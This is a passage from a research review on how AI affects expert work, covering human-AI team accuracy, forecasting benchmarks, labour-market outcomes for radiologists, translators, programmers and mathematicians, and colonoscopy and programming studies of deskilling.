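The evidence on less expert users is more mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 physicians at four levels, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists, on five cases of rare blood disease. The specialists did clearly better at first, but the differences between levels were no longer significant after everyone had seen a language model's suggested diagnoses. With seven doctors per level and five cases, the study is far too small to prove that the levels had become equal, but its findings are consistent with the customer service results.

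*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial of 1,298 people in which participants used a language model to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did much worse than the model did on its own. One likely reason is that people without training don't know which symptoms to mention, or which part of a long answer matters. This supports Autor's view that AI is most useful to people who already have solid basic training. But the gap may be temporary, because a model that asked better questions could close much of it without a doctor's help.

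Written cases make AI look more useful than it may be in a clinic, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that avoided this problem by using real patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's basic care without being doctors, treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with AI help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were also compatible with a slight increase. With so few failures, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Still, a 10-point gain on written cases evidently doesn't guarantee a noticeable change in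 a clinic.

The evidence from law is much more limited. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a trial of two AI tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering. Both tools improved the overall quality of work on most tasks. The participants were law students, so the trial doesn't show what an experienced partner would add.

### How an expert can make a good system worse

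Adding a trained doctor to an AI system can lower its score, and the pattern extends well beyond medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The combination usually beat the person alone but, on average, did worse than the better of the two alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by about half a standard deviation, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount.

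Simple arithmetic explains a good deal of this. Suppose an AI system is right in a share *a* of cases and an expert reviews every answer. The expert spoils a share *s* of the correct answers and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones. Together they are right in

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

of cases, which beats the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *as*. As the system improves, there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer mistakes to repair. The table shows what happens with an expert who wrongly overrules just 5% of correct answers.

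| AI's accuracy alone | Correct answers spoiled, per 100 cases | AI mistakes, per 100 cases | Share of mistakes the expert must repair to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 75% | 3.75 | 25 | 15% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 10 | 45% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 95% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | impossible |

An expert who greatly improves a mediocre AI system's results makes an excellent system's results worse, even though the expert is just as skilled as before.

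Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. As a result, access to the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

The opposite error, following wrong advice, can have a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists and 45% among the most experienced. Explaining the AI's advice doesn't reliably prevent this. In another experiment, cited in *AI Consilium*, pictures showing what the AI had based its advice on failed to protect clinicians from systematically biased recommendations.

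Better AI can also make people check less. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality for judging job applications. Those with the better system read the applications less carefully and made worse decisions than those with a deliberately flawed one. If that holds more widely, *r* in the formula falls while the share of mistakes an expert must repair rises.

Most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected used simple systems that predate today's language models, and results varied widely between them, so their averages don't describe a doctor working with a current model. The arithmetic applies to any model, though, and the tendency to trust advice at the wrong moments is a human one. Better design can reduce that tendency, as the 70-clinician trial suggests, and so can the format of the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic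 accuracy* found large differences between formats in radiology, and neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly beat having no AI.

### What an expert can still add

The formula also implies that experts remain valuable wherever the AI makes many mistakes that a trained person can recognise, most obviously in unusual cases. In 2023, consultants at Boston Consulting Group using GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, and worked 25% faster, when the tasks suited the model. On a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, their answers were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those of consultants without it. A 2026 model may well do that task easily, but better models are less likely to make it easy to notice when they have gone beyond what they do well, because their output looks equally fluent either way.

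People don't always have the advantage on unusual cases. In the customer service study, the tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems. An agent sees a few thousand chats and seldom comes across these problems, but the system had learned from the whole company's chats, which included enough examples. People are most likely to keep their advantage when a case is new to everyone.

A stronger argument for experts is that they know things the AI hasn't been told. The METR developers knew why things were done a certain way in their projects, and nobody had written the reasons down. A nurse may know that a patient isn't taking his tablets, even though he says he is. A more intelligent model doesn't remove this advantage, because it depends on what information the AI has access to. Better records might remove it, and so might giving the AI access to the meetings and conversations where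 people share this knowledge.

Experts also choose which problem to work on. The trials provide almost no evidence about this, because in nearly all of them a person had set the task before the AI saw it. The METR developers wrote their own lists of tasks, and physicians received cases somebody had judged worth diagnosing. This makes AI alone look more self-sufficient than it was, but it also means that no one in these trials tested whether AI would choose problems badly.

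### Chess and Go

People who expect experts and AI to remain partners often point to chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. He had recently beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. This time they drew 3–3, because the computers offset his advantage in calculation.

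An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. The winners' advantage was skill in handling computers, and the grandmasters' much deeper knowledge of chess did not make up for it. Admirers of human-machine teams took the result as proof that the right partnership beats either side alone, but it should have worried grandmasters about the value of their expertise.

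The teams' advantage lasted perhaps 10 to 15 years, fading as chess programs improved. Its end is hard to date, partly because strong programs draw so often that a small human contribution wouldn't show in the results. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly every game is now a draw.

Go hardly had such a period, because AI improved too quickly for mixed teams to develop. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, and by early 2017 it had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals.

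In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones, a threat the program did not detect. A system can evidently be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. But Pelrine learned the tactic from another computer program, which had discovered the weakness.

Board games are a good guide to tasks in which all the information is available and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Reading a standard scan comes fairly close to this, but running a whole medical practice doesn't, because patients leave things out and disagree about what they want. Chess therefore gives a reason to expect the partnership between experts and AI to be short on well-defined tasks, but only a weak reason to expect the same for entire professions.

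### Forecasters and machines, level for now

Forecasting real events is a more current test than the medical trials. Nobody knows the answers when the questions open, so a model can't have seen them in training. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It combines the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and scores the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

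| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots did not visibly gain on the professionals for a year, then closed most of the gap between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' remaining lead of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from luck. The change from spring to summer could also be chance, so it doesn't show that the bots are about to pull ahead.

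Individual professionals still had an edge. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The bots did better as a team because combining their forecasts cancels out some of their separate errors. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding dozens of weaker bots made the result worse. A human partner is supposed to provide a second opinion with different mistakes, and a few other good bots gave the best bot part of that benefit.

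The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern a single unprecedented event and were expected to favour human judgement. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

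Neither comparison includes a team of humans and AI. Such a team should have the best chance of beating either partner alone when the two are equally strong and make different mistakes, so professional forecasters in late 2026 may be in about the same position as chess players around 2000.

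## What has happened to professions whose core work AI can now do?

Trials measure how well people and machines do a task, but professionals' pay also depends on customers, employers and sometimes a legal monopoly. A machine that matches them at their main task might therefore not change their pay. AI has taken on the work that outsiders regard as the whole job of radiologists, translators, programmers and mathematicians, with very different results so far.

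### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage disagreed and that the argument seemed compelling.

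The United States has more radiologists than it had ten years ago, and they earn more. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that their number has grown by about 10%. Their average income in 2025 was $571,000 in a survey by the medical website Medscape, about eight times the average American wage of $69,770 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). In May 2026 the recruitment platform RadBoard counted 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

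Radiologists' pay is less spectacular when the figures are examined closely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their mean pay at only $353,960 in May 2023, for 31,960 people. Its survey leaves out the self-employed, among them many partners in private practices, and probably includes trainees, since a tenth of those counted earned less than $79,760. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, average income rose 48% between 2015 and 2025, but American consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so most of that increase was inflation. Radiologists' pay still grew faster than other doctors' in 2025. Physicians' pay overall rose about 3%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*, while estimates for radiologists range from 6.6% in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* to 9% in Medscape's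 survey.

Britain has a similar shortage without the high salaries. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* counted the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants in permanent National Health Service (NHS) posts, 32% fewer than the College thinks patients need. The number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year since 2020, and the number of consultants by 3.9%. NHS consultants earn nationally agreed salaries, so the shortage shows up mainly in the £362 million that hospitals spent in 2025 on outside firms, overtime and temporary cover. The College says this would pay for more than 3,000 consultants, or at most about £120,000 each. Hinton's advice has evidently not deterred doctors from applying, since there are now eleven applicants for every training place, compared with four in 2013.

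AI is now widely used in radiology. It helps to detect abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and some systems draft a preliminary interpretation (Wu, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, 2026). Radiology accounted for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by the time of CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, but only one in five says it has reduced their workload. Among departments that use it to help interpret scans, 13% report less work and 15% report more. One British radiologist said in the census that a stroke tool slows reporting down because its findings need checking and are often wrong. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University makes the same complaint about detection software in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's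 Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

Part of the reason is that the software has done worse in hospitals than in tests. Most of the products Mousa reviewed in 2025 look for a single finding in one kind of scan. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that supplied none of the training data, and one radiologist described a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Earlier software for reading mammograms had also disappointed. From 2001 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 had found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

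Current systems are broader, and some can draft radiology reports. In November 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to software that does this, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status speeds up the review but does not approve the product. British departments find report drafting the most helpful use of AI, although only 11% of them have tried it and only 24% of those say it saves work.

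Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that image interpretation took 36% of their time. British consultant radiologists now spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, including time with trainees beside them, and 16% in meetings where specialists from several fields discuss a patient. They spend the rest advising other doctors, teaching and doing administrative work.

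These figures allow a rough estimate of how better AI would affect the British shortage. The NHS has 68 consultants for every 100 it needs. If AI halved their reporting time and their other work per patient stayed the same, each consultant could handle about 32% more patients. The 68 would then do the work of about 89, cutting the shortage to 11%. If AI did all the reporting, the NHS would need only 52 consultants for every 100 it needs now, about a quarter fewer than it has. Rising demand would use up that surplus in roughly five years. The shortage therefore protects radiologists well if AI only helps them read scans, but much less well if AI can read scans without them.

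In the United States, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid still pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Europe has begun to allow exceptions to physician review. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained clearance for AI that can report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist looking at it (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The American radiologist Wendie Berg has warned, in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), that systems like this could upset pay, because breast radiologists' income now depends mainly on the volume of work they do. If every mammogram earns the same credit, the clearly normal ones that AI would take over pay the most per minute. Autor and Thompson's theory implies that the harder readings left over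 should command higher pay, but the fees would have to change first.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his 2016 forecast was too broad and referred only to image analysis. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Hinton now thinks he was wrong about timing but right about direction. Gans separates the forecast about reading scans, which was within Hinton's field, from the advice to stop training radiologists. That advice also depended on the rest of the job, how many scans doctors would order, and who could legally report them, none of which Hinton had special knowledge of.

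### Translation and other freelance work

Even before ChatGPT, as machine translation improved, clients began sending translators machine drafts to correct, a job known as post-editing. This work has moved from the fringe of the language industry to its centre, according to *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), and it pays less than translating from scratch.

Whether translators earn less per hour by correcting machine drafts depends on how much time the drafts save. Suppose a text takes four hours to translate and pays $100, or $25 an hour, and the client now offers $60 to correct a machine draft instead. To earn the same hourly pay, the translator has to finish in 2 hours and 24 minutes. Mistakes are harder to spot in a fluent draft than in a clumsy one. If a fluent draft may have dropped a "not", the translator has to compare every sentence with the original, and Rajpal argues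 that such work can take more care than a fresh translation.

Few good figures exist on how many people this affects. The official American wage survey counted roughly 50,000 interpreters and translators in May 2023, with median pay of about $57,000, but here too it excludes the self-employed, who matter far more in translation. Online freelance platforms provide better evidence. Demand on them has fallen since ChatGPT's release, most sharply for coding, writing and image generation. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, whose study Rajpal cites, found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost both contracts and earnings. Experienced freelancers with top ratings did no better than the rest and may have done worse.

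That last result conflicts with the expectation that AI will favour senior people. A likely explanation is that freelancers sell one task at a time. An accounting clerk whose employer automated the bookkeeping still had harder problems to solve as part of the same job, but a client who now gets translations from a machine has no other work to offer the translator.

Freelancers in other fields have told Rajpal, in interviews for a study still under way, that clients now generate routine work themselves and hire someone to repair it for less than they used to pay for original work. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that quality is only part of the reason, and that people pay less for work done with AI, even when it is equally good, because they think the worker put in less effort.

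Rajpal says the market treats correction as something almost anyone can do, although it takes real skill. If it does take skill, competition between clients should reward the people who have it, but this hasn't happened. Translation is unusual in that many clients can't read one of the two languages, so they can't tell a careful correction from a hasty one and have little reason to pay extra for care. Nobody requires them to have a translation corrected at all, except for official documents that need a certified translator. Professional associations publish guidance on translators' rates, but online freelancers don't have even that.

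Rajpal expects things to get worse as better models take over the correcting too, but this prediction comes from a short position paper that offers no data on rates over time to support it. The fall in freelance demand and the lower price of post-editing are better established.

### Software

Programming may be going the same way as translation, on a much larger scale. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2023, and their median pay was around $132,000.

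The best models of late 2026 often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *FrontierCode 2.0*, a demanding test published in October 2026 by Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, grades changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Even the strongest model therefore still produces a lot of work on this test that a maintainer would reject.

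Senior developers now more often review AI-written code and send it back for fixes. In a controlled study that Rajpal cites, Chen and colleagues found that AI agents took over much of the work of writing code, setting up the software it runs in and debugging, while the human increasingly acted as a reviewer. Some faults in the code are serious, such as security flaws that are easy to miss on a first reading, and finding one can take more experience than writing the function would have.

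This work is essentially post-editing, but its effect on pay seems to depend on whether the programmer is a freelancer or an employee. Rajpal reports that clients of freelance programmers regard review as the lighter job and pay less for it. Inside companies, reviewing other people's code was senior work long before AI, and staff developers earn a salary whether they write code or review it. Margondai and colleagues conclude that the shift towards checking and oversight is clear in experiments but barely visible in labour-market data, though an average across all developers could hide a fall in junior hiring. Some technology companies, including Snap and Block, have given AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. This is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, since a company that needs to cut costs may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many people.

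Companies require a person to approve software changes because mistakes are expensive. For most software, no law requires this approval, so companies can drop it as soon as they trust the machine more than the reviewer.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

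The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The volunteers who maintain Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own checks.

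In mathematics, a computer now does most of the checking when a proof is written in Lean. Referees used to spend months checking a long proof and could still miss a mistake. With a Lean proof, people need to confirm only that the short formal statement at the top correctly expresses the intended claim, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checking program is sound. This still requires experts, but only a few of them and little of their time.

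Alpöge's account is some evidence that a mathematician still contributes by choosing the approach. It comes from one person working on one problem at the company that built the model, so it can't show how much guidance the next problem will need. Mathematicians also teach, decide which questions are interesting and explain why a result is true, which most readers don't learn from a 76,000-line file.

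Most mathematicians work for universities and aren't paid by the proof, so AI-generated proofs don't directly lower their pay the way AI-generated drafts lower translators' pay. Universities and funders could still cut research posts if they conclude that they need fewer mathematicians, and AI could also make the career less attractive to people who would have filled those posts.

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), all at MIT, report answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

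With 268 answers, chance alone would move that figure by only five or six percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger worry, since the respondents average about five per institution and people alarmed by AI may well have been keener to take part. The question also does not distinguish between people who are less likely to stay because jobs look scarcer and those for whom the work has lost its appeal. And it records expectations, which may be wrong. Actual departures will take longer to show because academic hiring mostly follows a yearly cycle.

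The survey probably understates how strongly people feel now, because almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and all of them answered before the Riemann proof.

### Why the outcomes differ

| | Radiology | Translation and online freelancing | Software | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the AI's output cheaply? | Seldom, since the truth may take months to emerge | Not if the client reads only one of the languages | Partly, as automated tests miss many faults | Yes, once it is in Lean |
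| Does demand grow when the work gets cheaper? | It has in the past | Not enough to protect pay | Probably | There is hardly a market |
| Does the law require a licensed person? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| What lies outside the automated task? | Half or more of a hospital radiologist's time | Little, for someone who sells single texts | Deciding what to build, reviewing | Choosing problems, teaching, explaining |

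British hospitals more often report that AI reduces workload when its output is easier to check. Cancer centres use AI to outline tumours and organs on a scan before radiotherapy, and 76% of those that do say it reduces their workload, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. For AI that helps radiologists interpret scans, the figure is 13%. A cancer doctor can look at an outline and see whether it follows the edge of the tumour. To find what the software has missed, a radiologist must search the whole scan again, so the software doesn't save that work.

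Experts stay busy when AI's work is hard to check, but that alone doesn't keep them well paid. Neither patients nor translation clients can judge the work they receive. Radiologists' patients may sue, and insurers insist on a doctor's reading, but often no one requires a translator's client to use an expert, and the client may never discover a mistake. Experts are also at risk when the work is easy to check, as in mathematics, because their opinion is no longer needed on whether the machine is right.

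Rising demand has probably protected radiologists' jobs more than any weakness in the software has. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Waiting times for X-ray reports halved, doctors ordered more scans, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Something similar may be happening now, although an ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand even without AI. British emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while attendance per head stayed level, and the College suspects that many of these scans are unnecessary.

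Herpfer compares radiologists to accountants, who used spreadsheets to free up time for advisory work. Accounting clerks are a less reassuring comparison, because their numbers fell even though their pay rose.

The effect of the licence is harder to judge, because the rule prevents anyone from testing what would happen without it. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready to replace them on any large scale. If Katz is right, many radiology jobs now depend on the law. Work that requires no licence gives his view some support. Mousa points out that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, though a wrongly deleted post does far less harm than a missed cancer. The law's protection isn't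 permanent, either. The FDA has cleared a system called IDx-DR to screen diabetic patients for eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and its maker agrees to cover clinics for the software's errors if they follow the instructions.

People used to call radiologists the canary in the coal mine, the first to suffer if AI destroyed skilled jobs. Gans reasons that if radiologists had lost their jobs, something other than AI might have been the cause, but that their survival is good evidence that other skilled jobs are safe. This argument works only if other professions are in a similar position to radiology. Radiologists are licensed, demand for their work is growing fast, and most hospital radiologists spend at least half their time on something other than reading scans. Freelance translators have none of these advantages, and they are already worse off.

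Some radiologists' jobs are more like translators' than the averages suggest. AuntMinnie reports that in early 2026 nearly half the vacancies at radiology groups owned by private equity firms could be done entirely remotely, compared with about 13% at hospital systems. A radiologist who works from home sees few patients and advises fewer colleagues, so reading scans is nearly the whole job. If AI starts to push radiologists' pay down, it should happen in these jobs first.

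## Do people lose skills, or fail to learn them, when they work with AI?

Radiologists, translators and programmers now spend more of their time checking AI's work. They can do this because they once did the same work themselves many times. If they stop doing the work themselves, their ability to check it may fade, and people who start their careers with AI may never gain that ability.

People learn a skill by trying something, failing and trying again. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading completed proofs, and an AI system gives its user something very like a completed proof. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research showing that existing skills also fade without use, and that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. It treats an organisation's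 skill as a stock, made up of what survives from the previous period plus what new practice adds.

Suppose a team forgets a tenth of what it knows each year and regains it through practice, so that its skill stays at 100. An AI then takes over half of the practice. The team's skill is 95 after one year and 83 after four, and it eventually settles at 50. Real skills don't fade this evenly, but the example shows why the loss is easy to miss. It is slow, and the team's output may improve in the meantime because the AI more than makes up for what people have forgotten.

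*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, then without it again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved fewer puzzles per minute than their middle-round performance would have predicted, while those who had not asked solved more than predicted. Participants chose whether to ask, so the experiment can't show that AI made them worse, but it does show that an employer who judged the AI users by their assisted work would have overrated their ability to work without it.

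A study of skill loss has to test people without AI, before and after a period of using it, on cases of similar difficulty. It should also follow a comparison group that never used AI, because performance changes for many other reasons. The comparison group is essential when studying beginners, who have no earlier skill to measure. Even a well-designed study may not show whether people have lost the ability or have just stopped trying as hard.

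### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

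At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

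The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection fell at all four clinics, and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians who use AI.

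Critics mainly object that the patients before and after were different people. The later group was slightly younger and included more men. The adjustment covered these differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks it probably missed others. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

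The results with AI switched on add to this suspicion. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI but less than the 28.4% they found before they had the system. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI makes doctors worse without it, and that trials comparing doctors with and without AI therefore exaggerate its benefit. A change in patients seems the simpler explanation, although the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be chance.

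The study also lacks withdrawal times, which measure how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A hurried inspection finds less, whatever the doctor's skill. With only 19 doctors, a few can change the overall result a lot. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. People who start with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average next time, even if nothing about them has changed.

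Other measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. One of these measures, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is weak evidence against skill loss, because the drop of a fifth is proportionally about as large as the drop in the detection rate and only just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, is more reassuring. It stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the growths most likely to become cancer.

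If the fall was real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it. The doctors still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI marked growths for them. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marker may keep waiting when the system is off. Patients would suffer either way, but a doctor can probably break a habit of attention faster than relearn a lost skill.

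van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors may watch the screen less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel lining and to judge which growths matter. The study did not measure those other tasks, so this remains a guess. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

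### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) that was 5 millimetres or larger.

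| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This does not rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the true rate after AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, and the lower end would be a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in their last phase.

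The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were tested without AI while they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI, which fits the idea that inattention caused it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the system, and they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial left out growths under 5 millimetres, which a distracted doctor is probably most likely to miss. Neither study found a clear decline in detecting larger growths.

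A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports no decline in the doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI across more than 4,700 matched cases. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years anyway. Together, the three studies suggest so far that a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is unlikely, and that a temporary lapse of attention is plausible but unproven.

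### Learning with an assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people learning skills is stronger than the evidence that it makes them lose skills, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. The others could search the web and read the instructions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

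The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Engineers would need this skill to check code written by AI. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

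More than half of the participants had been writing code for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes them as mostly junior engineers. Their general experience evidently did not protect them when the material was new.

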